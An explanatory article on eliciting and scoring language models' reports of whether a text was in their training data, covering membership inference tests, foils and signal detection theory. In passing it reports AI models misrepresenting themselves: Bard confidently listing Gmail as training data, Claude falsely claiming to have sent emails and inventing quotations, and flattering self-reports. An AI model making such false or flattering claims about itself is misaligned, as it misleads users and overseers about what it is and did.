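# Asking AI systems whether a text was in their training data: eliciting and scoring graded familiarity reports

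## What it means to ask a model whether it has seen a text

A familiarity report is a language model's statement of whether a given text was in its training data, ideally with a degree of confidence. A language model is a program that predicts text, and its training data is the enormous collection of documents its developer used to adjust those predictions. Many developers keep that collection secret, so outsiders who want to know whether it included a certain book, exam or article often ask the model, which usually gives a fluent answer.

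One such answer caused a small scandal in March 2023, when Google opened its chatbot Bard to some users. Within a day, according to the Australian Computer Society's news report *Google denies training its AI with your emails* (2023), the academic Kate Crawford asked Bard where its dataset came from. Bard listed public sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, data from partner companies, and "Google's internal data", including Gmail. Crawford posted the exchange on 21 March. AppleInsider's *No, Google Bard is not trained on Gmail data* reproduced her post, in which she assumed that the answer was "flat out wrong", since otherwise Google was crossing serious legal lines. Google replied that Bard was an early experiment and would make mistakes, and that Gmail was not in its training data.

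The denial did not satisfy everyone. beSpacific's *Why won't Google give a straight answer* carried an argument from Skiff, a rival email vendor with an interest in the matter, that Google had trained an earlier feature, Smart Compose, on users' emails and had worded its denials about Bard only in the present tense. On the other side, Willison (2023), in *Don't trust AI to talk accurately about itself*, pointed to Google's published description of the training data for LaMDA, the model underneath Bard. Half of that data was dialogue from public forums, and the rest was code pages, Wikipedia and other web text.

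Bard's answer could not settle whether its training data included Gmail emails. As Willison explained, a language model continues text, and a list that includes Search and Gmail is a likely continuation of "Google's internal data", whether or not it is true. Bard would probably have given much the same answer with or without the emails in its training data, so the answer is little evidence either way. Even a correct answer might not have come from memory, because Bard could search the web and might have found a description of LaMDA there.

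Developers now give similar advice about their own products. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini, Bard's successor, can misrepresent how it works, including when a user asks about its training. On a related question, OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT cannot reliably determine whether it wrote a text that a user shows it, and may make up an answer. Anthropic's support pages say that its model Claude sometimes falsely claims to have done things, such as sending an email (*Claude is producing links that don't work* (2026)), and can produce convincing quotations with no basis in fact (*Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*). Invented quotations matter here because a model may use one to support a claim that it has seen a text.

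But Crawford asked about a whole dataset. Someone who asks about a single text can show it to the model, which then processes the same words it may have been trained on. If that training left a trace, the trace might affect the answer.

### What training leaves behind

A language model consists mainly of weights, a billion numbers or more, which turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). During training, software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was. An optimisation routine shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text, while the text itself stays in the developer's files.

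Training is so large that any single document contributes very little to it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes one official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The stage ran for 23,852 updates of about two million tokens each. An article contributes a small part of one update to the weights, mixed with the contributions of everything else in the batch, and thousands of later updates then change the same weights. The weights contain no list of titles that the model could look up.

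After training on a text, a model may be able to reproduce it word for word. It may retain only the gist, such as the facts, the argument and some of the style. It may assign a slightly higher probability to the text's words, with a difference too small to show in anything it writes. Or the text may leave no measurable trace.

Psychologists distinguish recognition, judging that a presented item has been met before, from recall, producing the item or its continuation from memory. A person may recognise a line of verse but be unable to finish it. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, applied the distinction to 19 models by training them on 600 sentences from recent blogs. The recognition test counted a success when a model's loss was lower on a studied sentence than on a foil, an unseen sentence. The recall test supplied the first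 half of a studied sentence and let the model complete it. After a single exposure, almost all the models had very high recognition scores, even when the foil differed from the studied sentence by one synonym. Most reached near-perfect recall only after three exposures, and in the one model that Orhan followed over time, recall fell steeply within ten further updates on new text.

These results may not carry over to ordinary pretraining, because Orhan chose the training settings to maximise memory and trained the models on the 600 sentences alone, without trillions of tokens of other text. Orhan also computed the recognition scores by comparing two losses, without asking the models anything. The scores therefore show that the models retained a trace of the sentences, but leave open whether a model could have reported it.

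Banaei and colleagues came much closer to ordinary conditions. They reran the official training stage with extra documents, adding one chosen at random from each of 7,814 matched pairs and leaving the other out. They compared the result with the Allen Institute's own model, which had the same training data apart from those substitutions. Documents added once gained an average of 0.0221 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), which makes each token about 2 percent more probable. Research papers that were left out gained about 4 percent, apparently because the model had trained on other papers like them. Exposure therefore has a real average effect, but that effect hardly identifies any one document. Even with the comparison model, a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unseen documents caught only 3.8 percent of the seen ones.

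How well a model remembers a text also depends on how often and when the text appeared in training. In the same experiment, with the same comparison model, the test caught most of the inserted research papers once each had been added somewhere between four and eight times. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without inserted passages and found that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, so a model remembers a password that appears once better if the corpus is small. It also found that models can forget a text that does not appear again. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) had already found that the probability a model assigns to a fact jumps right after the update that contains it, then falls as training continues without it.

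### Four links between a text and a truthful report

For a report to be truthful because of memory, the text must have been in the training data (exposure), exposure must have left a lasting trace, the model must be able to access that trace when asked, and the report must reflect it.

Whether a model has seen a text depends on what counts as the text. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, searched two published training corpora for passages from novels that are certainly in both, in many copies. Searches for sentences of 10 to 16 words reliably found matches, but searches for a 140-word paragraph typically found none, because the copies differ in punctuation and line breaks. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) treats near-duplicates as members of the training data for this reason. The question has a definite answer only if it specifies which version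 is meant and how close a copy has to be.

The trace can fail to form, or fade. For sentences with ordinary copy counts, Nik Khah found a rank correlation of only about -0.08 between how much more often one model family had been trained on a sentence than another and the difference in their losses on it (-1 would be a perfect relation). When no trace remains, a model should therefore report "I cannot tell", because a confident "no" would be unjustified even if correct. Similarly, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* notes that failure to extract a text from a model does not show that the text was absent from its training data.

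Access is the link people most often take for granted. A text's trace consists of slightly altered probabilities for its own words, but a model answers a question about the text in other words, such as "yes" or "70 percent". Ordinary training on text gives no direct reason for the trace to influence that answer. The nearest direct evidence concerns knowledge of facts. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught seven models new facts and checked whether each model's judgment of what it could answer kept up. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the quality of the self-judgment fell in six. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher self-rating to a question it answers correctly than to one it answers wrongly, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the worst case, a model with 3 billion parameters gained 12 percentage points of accuracy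 while its AUC dropped from 0.739 to about 0.52. Further training on the judgment itself reversed the decline, which suggests that developers can build access. The same may not hold for memory of particular texts.

The last link breaks when something other than the trace shapes the answer. Developers train chat models again on preferred responses, which can teach them to give a stock denial or to agree too readily with the user. This later training need not erase the trace. Banaei and colleagues put their models through the official version of it and found that 89 percent of the average effect remained. Models' statements about their own behaviour still give some reason for worry. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that these statements were mostly generic to AI assistants and tended to be flattering.

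A report can also be correct without being based on any memory of the text. A model that answers "yes" whenever it is asked about a famous old book will usually be right.

### Three questions that sound alike

Suppose a journal article from the 1980s described an experiment that textbooks retold for decades, but the article itself was behind a paywall and never entered the training data. A model trained on those textbooks can truthfully say that it knows how the experiment came out, and that it knows of the article, because the textbooks name it. It should still answer no if asked whether the article was in its training data. Only this last question is about exposure, and a model that answers either of the others instead will wrongly report having seen texts that it knows well only at second hand.

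Fu and colleagues studied asking a model whether its answer is correct. They divided the model's probability for "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then compared the result with whether the answer was correct. This comparison doesn't require training records, because anyone can grade the answer. Asking whether the model has seen a text is different, because correct answers, however many, can't establish whether the text was in the training data.

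Knowing of a work is harder to separate from exposure to its text, because famous works tend to be copied more often. Nik Khah tested how well a low loss separates real sentences from versions with one word changed. The AUC was 0.60 for ordinary sentences from the middle of novels. It was 0.83 for twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies each, though the margin of error is wide for such a small set. At such counts, the two independently assembled corpora agree on which sentences are common because those sentences are famous everywhere. A strong response to a famous line may therefore reflect exposure, fame, or both. One way around this problem is to use the models of Wei and colleagues, who randomly inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into the training data and know which ones they included.

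### Discrimination and calibration

Graded reports can be judged on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, also called sensitivity, is how well the reports separate seen texts from unseen ones. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match the facts. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for a model's confidence in its answers. It reports that discrimination is generally weak to moderate and that calibration results are mixed, with overconfidence common.

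A model can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. For example, a model might be asked about ten texts, five of which were in its training data. If it gives 60 percent to every seen text and 55 percent to every unseen one, its discrimination is perfect, because any cutoff between the two numbers separates the two groups. But its calibration is poor, because all of the texts at 60 percent were in the data and none of those at 55 percent were. If it instead gives 50 percent to all ten, its calibration is perfect, because half of them were in the data, but its reports are useless for distinguishing seen texts from unseen ones.

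Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Someone with texts known to be in or out of the training data can learn that a model's "60" means "almost certainly" and relabel the scale, but relabelling cannot help if the model gives every text the same number. Psychologists measure discrimination with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a person's ability to tell old items from new ones and their readiness to say "old".

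### Who wants a graded answer

People who test AI systems worry that test questions have leaked into the training data, because a model that has memorised an exam scores well without having the skill. If a model is asked whether it has seen each of 1,000 questions and answers "yes" to 40, the examiner has to guess how firm each "yes" is. With graded answers, the examiner can remove the most suspect questions first, recompute the score at several cut-offs, and see whether the result depends on those questions.

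Rights holders want to know whether a developer trained a model on their books or articles. Wei and colleagues note that US courts have not settled whether such training is fair use, and the degree of memorisation may come to matter. No familiarity report could be enough to support a legal claim by itself, but a publisher with thousands of titles could use graded answers to decide which ones are worth an expensive extraction attempt or a formal request for records.

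A library is more likely to ask about a collection than about one book. If a model's answers averaged 30 percent across 200 local histories and were well calibrated for that kind of material, the library could estimate that about 60 of the books were in the training data, though it could not name any one of them with confidence. Similarly, Banaei and colleagues, using token probabilities and a comparison model, could seldom identify a single document, but 13 matched pairs gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting training on a collection. Rounding each answer to yes or no before adding them up discards some of the evidence. Adding does not help if the errors are all in the same direction, as they would be if the model were rating how old or well known the books are.

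When researchers rerun a published experiment with a language model in place of human participants, the model may reproduce a famous finding because the paper was in its training data. With graded familiarity reports, researchers could choose the least familiar studies, or check whether the model's results match the human results less closely as familiarity falls. They would need to ask separately about the paper's text and its result, because the training data may include many summaries of the finding but not the paper itself.

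## Building a test set with known answers

To evaluate a model's familiarity reports, a tester needs some texts known to be in the training data and some known not to be. Several widely used collections of this kind turned out to measure something other than memory, mostly because of how their makers chose the unseen texts. Before choosing texts, the tester has to define "seen".

### What counts as seen

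Suppose a tester shows a model the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, from the British publisher's e-book, and asks whether the text was in its training data. The model could have been trained on either of two corpora. The only text related to the book in Corpus A is a scan of the American edition, which has a different title and some different words. Corpus B includes a French translation and many web pages about the book, a few of which quote its opening sentence in English.

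| What counts as "seen" | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| This exact file | No | No |
| The same wording in another copy, allowing small differences | Yes | No |
| An excerpt of at least one sentence | Yes | Yes |
| A translation | No | Yes |
| Discussion of the work | No | Yes |

A model that has seen discussion of a work may not have seen the text itself, as with the paywalled article described earlier. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) mention authors who sued OpenAI and offered ChatGPT's summary of their book as evidence, although a model could have written one from the book's Wikipedia page.

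For most purposes, a text should count as seen if the same wording was in the training data, even in another copy. A model can't be expected to identify the exact file it was trained on, and if one matching sentence is enough, nearly every famous book counts as seen. The tester should write down the chosen standard as a rule that a program can apply, such as "a training document shares a run of 50 words with the passage, ignoring punctuation". The question must match the rule. If only one page of a book was in the training data, a model that correctly reports not having seen the whole book will be marked wrong by an answer key that counts one page as enough.

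Before inserting their test passages into a training corpus, Wei and colleagues removed all 7,540 documents that matched a passage and dropped short passages that would have produced too many accidental matches. This made it much safer to assume that a passage they had not inserted was absent from the corpus.

### Where the answers come from

For most commercial models, dates are the only way to label texts as seen or unseen. The developer announces a cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, and the tester treats later texts as unseen and well-known earlier ones as seen. Neither assumption is safe. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer may update a model without changing the official cutoff, and that OpenAI acknowledges using some later data. A developer may also have copied a newspaper's website a year before the cutoff and so missed the last year of articles. Even if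 every label is right, the seen texts are all older than the unseen ones, so a model can score well by guessing when a text was written.

When a model's training data is published, testers can search it directly. Pythia, for example, is a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection. But searches make mistakes too. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) examined sequences that a Pythia model could reproduce although they seemed to be rare in the Pile. About a fifth were variants that differed in spacing, punctuation or wording, which an exact search undercounts. More than half followed a template whose variable parts were usually already in the prompt, so the model may have completed them without remembering them.

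A search also doesn't make the two groups alike, because the books in a corpus are not a random sample of all books. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) therefore recommends collections that were split at random. The Pile has an official test set that is excluded from its training set. DataComp-LM, a benchmark for choosing training data, offers random samples from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, along with models trained on filtered versions of those samples. The rest of the pool can supply the unseen texts if the tester runs them through the same filter. Searching for duplicates is still worthwhile, because the same web page can land on both sides of a random split.

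### Assigning texts at random

A tester who can train a model can randomly choose which texts to include in its training data. This costs more, but the tester knows for certain which texts were included, and the included and excluded texts differ only by chance. Testers who cannot train a model from scratch may be able to fine-tune one instead, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts.

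One workable design starts with an open chat model and 1,200 passages of about 250 tokens each, all written after the model's training data was collected. Huang and colleagues chose 100 such passages from the internet and checked that none overlapped with the Pile by 50 characters or more. It also helps to discard passages that the model already predicts suspiciously well. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes scoring book excerpts with a model that had not trained on that collection, to remove duplicates, outliers and excerpts the model had apparently already memorised.

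The tester then arranges the passages in 600 pairs, matched for source, month, length and subject. A coin toss decides which passage in each pair goes into the fine-tuning data and which stays out. A second random draw decides how often each included passage appears: 300 appear once, 150 four times, 100 sixteen times and 50 sixty-four times. Wei and colleagues used levels of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies, also with fewer passages at the high counts. Several levels are needed because a failure at one level is hard to interpret. If reports are no better than chance for passages seen once but accurate for those seen 64 times, the model can report a strong trace, and a single exposure was too weak. If reports are at chance at every level, the model may be unable to report even a strong trace.

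These choices produce 5,700 insertions, or about 1.4 million tokens. Spread through 150 million tokens of ordinary text, they make up about 1 percent of the training data. Wei and colleagues kept their insertions to 0.08 percent of their smaller corpus because earlier work had found that a model can deteriorate when repeated text exceeds about 3 percent.

The design also needs a control model, which starts from the same weights and trains on the same ordinary text in the same order, but without the 600 chosen passages. Huang and colleagues built their control and treatment models this way. The tester asks both models about all 1,200 passages. Some passages get high familiarity ratings even from models that never trained on them, so the control's rating serves as a baseline for each passage. The comparison also reveals spillover. If the fine-tuned model rates even the held-out twins higher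 than the control does, training has made it more likely to claim familiarity with that whole kind of text.

Results from fine-tuning probably overstate the model's ability to recognize training text. When Huang and colleagues inserted a passage once, the length the model could reproduce peaked 25 to 100 updates later and was shorter with larger batches. Even at its peak, a model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced only about 12 tokens at a batch size of 128, while Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. A tester should therefore continue training on ordinary text after the last insertion and ask again at several points. A tester could also use the models that Wei and colleagues released, which had the passages in their pretraining data and come with matching controls. Since pretraining teaches a model only to continue text, those models may first need some training to answer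 questions.

### Checking the set with a blind baseline

Das and colleagues examined eight published datasets for membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. For each dataset, they built a classifier that used only the texts, or the image captions for LAION-MI, without any output from the model. Such a classifier should do no better than chance on a fair dataset, but on all eight it beat the best published attack.

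| Dataset | Measure | Best attack using the model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Hit rate at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
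| LAION-MI | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Three of these margins are tiny, and the comparison slightly favoured the blind classifiers, since most of them learned from labelled examples in the same dataset. Still, any blind score well above chance is a problem for a dataset, even if the attack scores higher, because it shows that the seen and unseen texts differ in kind, and an attack might be exploiting that difference.

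The seen and unseen texts often differed in age. WikiMIA took its seen texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages about events after 2022, so a method that looked only for dates in the text beat the best attack. Narrowing the gap to a single month reduced the problem but did not remove it. Papers from March 2023 were still about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a file name connected with a March conference deadline.

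The Gutenberg dataset matched seen and unseen books by original publication date, from 1850 to 1910, but the unseen books were added to the Project Gutenberg website later. In the meantime, the site had changed its standard preface, so that a link ending in ".htm" now ended in ".html". The classifier used such details to tell the two groups apart. Even without the prefaces, it identified 16.6 percent of the seen books while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the unseen ones.

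Anyone can run the same check on their own set in an afternoon. It uses the texts exactly as the model will see them, including headers and file names if the prompt shows those. The first step is to extract every date and test whether the latest date in each text predicts the label. The second is to train a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, on 80 percent of the texts and score it on the rest, repeating with different splits until every text has been scored. Each split should keep an author's texts on the same side. When Das and colleagues separated authors in BookMIA, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, so part of the original score had come from recognising authors or their characters.

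A third check is to look for words and phrases that give away which texts were seen. From all runs of one to five words, the tester picks the one that is most common in seen texts relative to unseen ones, then adds the next best, and so on. The tester then counts how many held-out texts contain any of the chosen runs. This can expose a small group of obvious cases that an average score hides.

With 100 seen and 100 unseen texts, luck moves an AUC by about 0.04 in either direction, so a score of 0.65 is a concern but 0.54 is not. The words that the classifier relies on usually show what went wrong. After repairing the set, the tester should run the checks again and publish the blind score beside the model's. A set with a low blind score may still be flawed, because a language model can pick up differences in style or subject that word counts miss. Random assignment protects better against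 such differences.

### Why a good test cannot prove a particular case

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference cannot prove that a model trained on a particular text, and their argument applies equally to familiarity reports. Suppose a model does well on a carefully built test set and then reports 95 percent confidence that it trained on a certain novelist's book. By that reasoning, the report would not give the novelist proof to take to court.

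To show that the result isn't a false alarm, the novelist needs to know how often a model not trained on the book would give the same answer. That would require retraining the model without the book, probably many times. Outsiders don't have the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford the computing even if they did, so they can't put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for that book.

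The false-alarm rate for a disputed text is usually estimated by counting false alarms on other texts that the model certainly has not seen. This gives an average over those texts, which can be badly wrong for the disputed text if it is unusual. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a text so predictable that half of all models not trained on it would still assign it a very low loss, while every comparison text gets a high one. The comparison texts would produce no false alarms, but the actual rate for the predictable text would be 50 percent.

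Others have proposed comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues return to Harry Potter and suppose that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the book from its training data, the model would still assign the real text a higher probability than the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of pages about Harry Potter. Publishing the book changed the rest of the training data, so a fair comparison would need a world in which everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

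Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One is a random canary, a meaningless string that the owner draws at random from a list of candidates and hides in the text before publication. Later the owner ranks all the candidates by how familiar they are to the model. If the model never trained on the canary, the ranking doesn't depend on which candidate was drawn, so the canary is equally likely to land at any rank. If the owner claims a detection only when the canary is among the top *k* of *N* candidates, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most *k*/*N*. For the top ten of 1,000 candidates, that is 1 percent.

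This reasoning holds no matter how the owner measures familiarity, so a model's own ratings would work, provided that ties count against the owner. Ties would be common if a model rated hundreds of random strings at zero. But the owner has to act before publication, so the method doesn't help with books already in print.

A watermark spreads a similar signal through the whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and green words appear in the text slightly more often than they otherwise would. A model trained on enough of this text will also use green words more often. According to Zhang and colleagues, detection works when as little as 5 percent of the training text is watermarked, but a single publisher could hardly supply that share of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

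Verbatim extraction works for texts that are already published. If a short prompt makes the model produce a long passage that nobody could have guessed, the model is unlikely to have produced it by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, so 100 prompts and a million continuations would give a rate of 1 in 10,000. They acknowledge that this simplifies by treating all continuations as equally likely. The passage has to be hard to guess because a model can produce predictable text, such as number sequences or the templates that Huang and colleagues found, without having seen that particular text.

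Test sets can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference in experiments where the researcher controls the training data, and as a way to choose which texts to put through a more resource-intensive check.

### Choosing foils

The unseen items in a test, the foils, determine which mistakes it can catch. An invented title catches a model that reports having seen anything that sounds plausible. No such text exists, so the report is false however "seen" is defined. The title has to sound real, which is difficult. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compared real statements with invented ones that contained similar pairs of neighbouring words. Models still assigned the invented statements lower probabilities, so a model might reject a foil merely because it looks odd. Fictional statements got higher probabilities than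 the invented ones, which is a reason not to borrow a made-up book title from a novel that may have been in the training data.

Unpublished texts, such as old school essays or rejected manuscripts, test whether a model mistakes ordinary writing for something it has seen. They should resemble the seen texts in quality as well as subject, because a model can easily tell a polished article from a rough draft. They are best used once, since a company may train on what people send to its chatbot.

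A paraphrase keeps a text's content but changes its wording, so if a model rates the original and the paraphrase as equally familiar, its report probably reflects the subject or story rather than the wording. In *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025) made foils from August 2017 news articles so that the originals and foils would have the same date. They translated articles into French and back, replaced 15 percent of the tokens with another model's guesses, or had a model rewrite the whole text. On this dataset, their detector, which uses a model's internal activity, reached an AUC of 0.997 for one model, compared with 0.718 for an earlier method.

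That score may reflect how the foils were made more than what the model remembers. Only the unseen texts had been altered by a machine, and the detector learned from 100 labelled examples of each kind, so it could have learned to spot machine-altered prose. Das and colleagues found this problem in LAION-MI, where only the unseen captions had been machine-translated, by a program that never produced certain characters. Wei and colleagues avoided it by writing pairs of paraphrases and inserting one of each pair, chosen at random, into the training data, so that neither version was more likely to be the seen one.

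A near-duplicate differs only slightly from the original text, perhaps by one word or a character's name. It tests whether a report depends on the exact wording. But if the tester's rule counts close copies as seen, "yes" is the correct answer for a near-duplicate of a seen text, not a false alarm.

### The over-claiming questionnaire

Psychologists have long used invented items to catch people who claim to know more than they do. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire with 150 names and terms from ten fields, including history, physical science and consumer products. Three in every group of 15 are invented. People rate each item from 0, "never heard of it", to 6, "know it very well".

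A study of 137 students counted any familiarity rating above 0 as a claim. The students claimed 44 percent of the real items and 25 percent of the invented ones. Without the invented items, the 44 percent would have looked like knowledge. The researchers used both rates to calculate separate scores for discrimination between real and invented items and for readiness to claim familiarity. Discrimination correlated with performance on an intelligence test and readiness correlated with narcissism, though psychologists still disagree about what the readiness score measures. In another experiment, people claimed less familiarity after reading a warning that some items did not exist. The instructions to a model could have a similar effect, so a tester should keep them fixed or vary them on purpose.

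Ratings show how hits and false alarms change together as the standard for a claim rises, which Paulhus Lab's *Overclaiming* gives as a reason to prefer a scale to yes-or-no answers. *Vocabulary overclaiming* cautions that the choice of foils affects how often people claim to know them, and that claiming to know a real word does not prove that someone does. Both cautions apply to models. A tester can give a model more foils than a psychologist can give a person, because people get bored. With 30 foils and a true false-alarm rate of 25 percent, one respondent's measured rate will typically be off by about 8 percentage points, while 300 foils reduce that to about 2.5.

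In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave the questionnaire to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to try to measure its tendency to invent facts. One of the foils was "choraline", which sounds like a chemical. The model got a perfect score both times, and Speed dropped the questionnaire because it was not going to reveal that tendency. The foils may have been too easy for a system trained on so much text. The model may also have seen the questionnaire in training, since the 2003 article prints a sample page. Speed thought such contamination was unlikely to matter much, because many of the tests in the study were hard to find. Still, an invented item is no longer a safe foil once it has been published, so a new test needs new foils.

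## What research on human recognition memory supplies

A model's yes-or-no answers to every text in a test set give the tester a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Psychologists have long had to interpret the same two numbers, because people differ in how readily they claim to remember things. *Recognition Memory* (Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell, 2022) describes the standard experiment, in which people study a list of words or pictures and then, after a delay, see the studied items mixed with new ones. They judge each item "old" or "new", often on a scale from "sure it was on the list" to "sure it was not".

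### Why yes-or-no answers are hard to compare

Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, imagine two people, Tim and John, who each look at 1,000 objects and then judge whether each of those objects, and each of 1,000 new ones, is "old" or "new". Tim calls 900 of the old objects and 500 of the new ones "old", while John calls 800 of the old objects and 150 of the new ones "old". John's memory scores higher on all the usual formulas.

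But Tim says "old" on the basis of much weaker memories than John does. If Tim required the "fairly strong" memories that John requires, he would call 850 of the old objects and 100 of the new ones "old", doing better than John on both. The numbers are invented, though Brady and colleagues modelled them on a real memory task.

Models present the same difficulty, because chat training can leave them with a stock denial or a habit of agreeing, regardless of any trace a text has left. Brady and colleagues recommend either asking which of two items was seen before, or collecting graded ratings and examining the results at every possible cutoff.

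### Separating memory from willingness

Signal detection theory comes from research on perception, such as studies of whether a listener can hear a faint tone in noise. Applied to memory, it assumes that each item produces some evidence that the person has seen it before. Unseen items produce some evidence too, because they resemble things the person knows, but seen items produce more on average. The person answers "old" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff.

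In the simplest version, the evidence for seen and unseen items follows two normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread. The unit is that spread, one standard deviation, and the mean for unseen items is set to 0. The mean for seen items is then d′ (d-prime), and the cutoff is *k*. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

The false-alarm rate F is the share of the unseen distribution that lies above *k*, so z(F) = −*k*. The hit rate H is the share of the seen distribution above the same cutoff, so z(H) = d′ − *k*. Subtracting one from the other removes the cutoff and leaves sensitivity:

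d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, is the distance from the cutoff to the midpoint between the two means, or *k* − d′/2:

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A respondent with a positive c needs more evidence than the midpoint before saying "old", and one with a negative c needs less.

These formulas work only if the assumption about the two distributions is right. Tim's first set of answers gives a d′ of 1.28 and his stricter answers would give 2.32, although his memory is the same. John's d′ is 1.88, so which of them seems to remember more depends on the cutoff Tim uses. Ratings make it possible to check the assumption, which can't be done with a single pair of rates.

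### Four hundred rated texts

Suppose a model rates 200 seen and 200 unseen texts on a scale from 6 ("sure I have seen it") to 1 ("sure I have not"). Each row below shows how many texts received a given rating, then the rates that result if that rating and all higher ratings count as "seen".

| Rating | Seen texts | Unseen texts | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
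| 6 | 50 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 40 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 30 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.61 | −0.98 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |

If ratings of 4 and above count as "seen", the model's ratings count as "seen" for 50 + 40 + 30 = 120 of the 200 seen texts and 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 of the 200 unseen texts. The hit rate is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 0.30. Since z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d′ is 0.78 and c is 0.14, which indicates a slight bias toward "unseen".

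The first five rows give five points on the ROC curve, which plots hit rate against false-alarm rate. The curve starts at (0, 0), where no text counts as seen, and ends at (1, 1), where every text does. Joining the points with straight lines makes six strips under the curve, with areas of 0.006, 0.035, 0.079, 0.135, 0.206 and 0.238. These add up to an AUC of about 0.70, the chance that a random seen text has a higher rating than a random unseen one, counting ties as half.

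The AUC uses the whole scale, but d′ depends on the row. From the same answers, a tester who counted only ratings of 6 would report a d′ of 0.97, and one who counted ratings of 2 and above would report 0.61. Plotting z(H) against z(F) for the five rows gives a nearly straight line, known as a z-ROC, with a slope of about 0.83. If the seen and unseen distributions had equal spread, the slope would be 1 and every row would have the same d′.

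When the slope differs from 1, researchers often report d_a, which divides the distance between the means by a kind of average of the two spreads. If *s* is the slope, d_a is √(2/(1 + *s*²)) times the height at which the line crosses z(F) = 0. Here that height is 0.70, so d_a is about 0.76.

If a model makes no false alarms, its false-alarm rate is 0, and z(0) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each response count and 1 to each total, so zero false alarms on 200 texts gives a rate of 0.5/201.

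### What the slope means

If both distributions are normal, the slope equals the standard deviation for unseen items divided by the standard deviation for seen ones. A slope of 0.83 means that the standard deviation is about 1.2 times as large for seen texts as for unseen ones. People show the same asymmetry, and Spanton and Berry (2020), in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, give 0.8 as a common slope in human experiments. Psychologists agree that the asymmetry exists but have argued for decades about its cause.

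The psychologist John Wixted is a leading defender of the unequal-variance account. In this view, memory strength varies along a single scale, and studying an item adds to its strength. Study adds more to some items than to others, because attention wanders and some items are easier to remember, so it raises the average strength and also widens the distribution. If the strength of unseen items has a standard deviation of 1 and the added strength varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.66, the strength of seen items has a standard deviation of about 1.2.

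Andrew Yonelinas proposed instead that recognition draws on two processes. As Yonelinas (2001) explains, recollection retrieves some detail of the study event, or fails to, while familiarity comes in degrees and works as signal detection theory describes. Recollection succeeds for a proportion R of the studied items, which then get high confidence. The rest depend on familiarity, with equal spread for old and new items:

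H = R + (1 − R) × Φ(d′ − *k*)

Φ reverses z, turning standard deviations back into a proportion. People cannot recollect studying unstudied items, so the false-alarm rate is still Φ(−*k*). Recollection therefore adds hits at the confident end of the scale without adding false alarms, which pushes the slope below 1.

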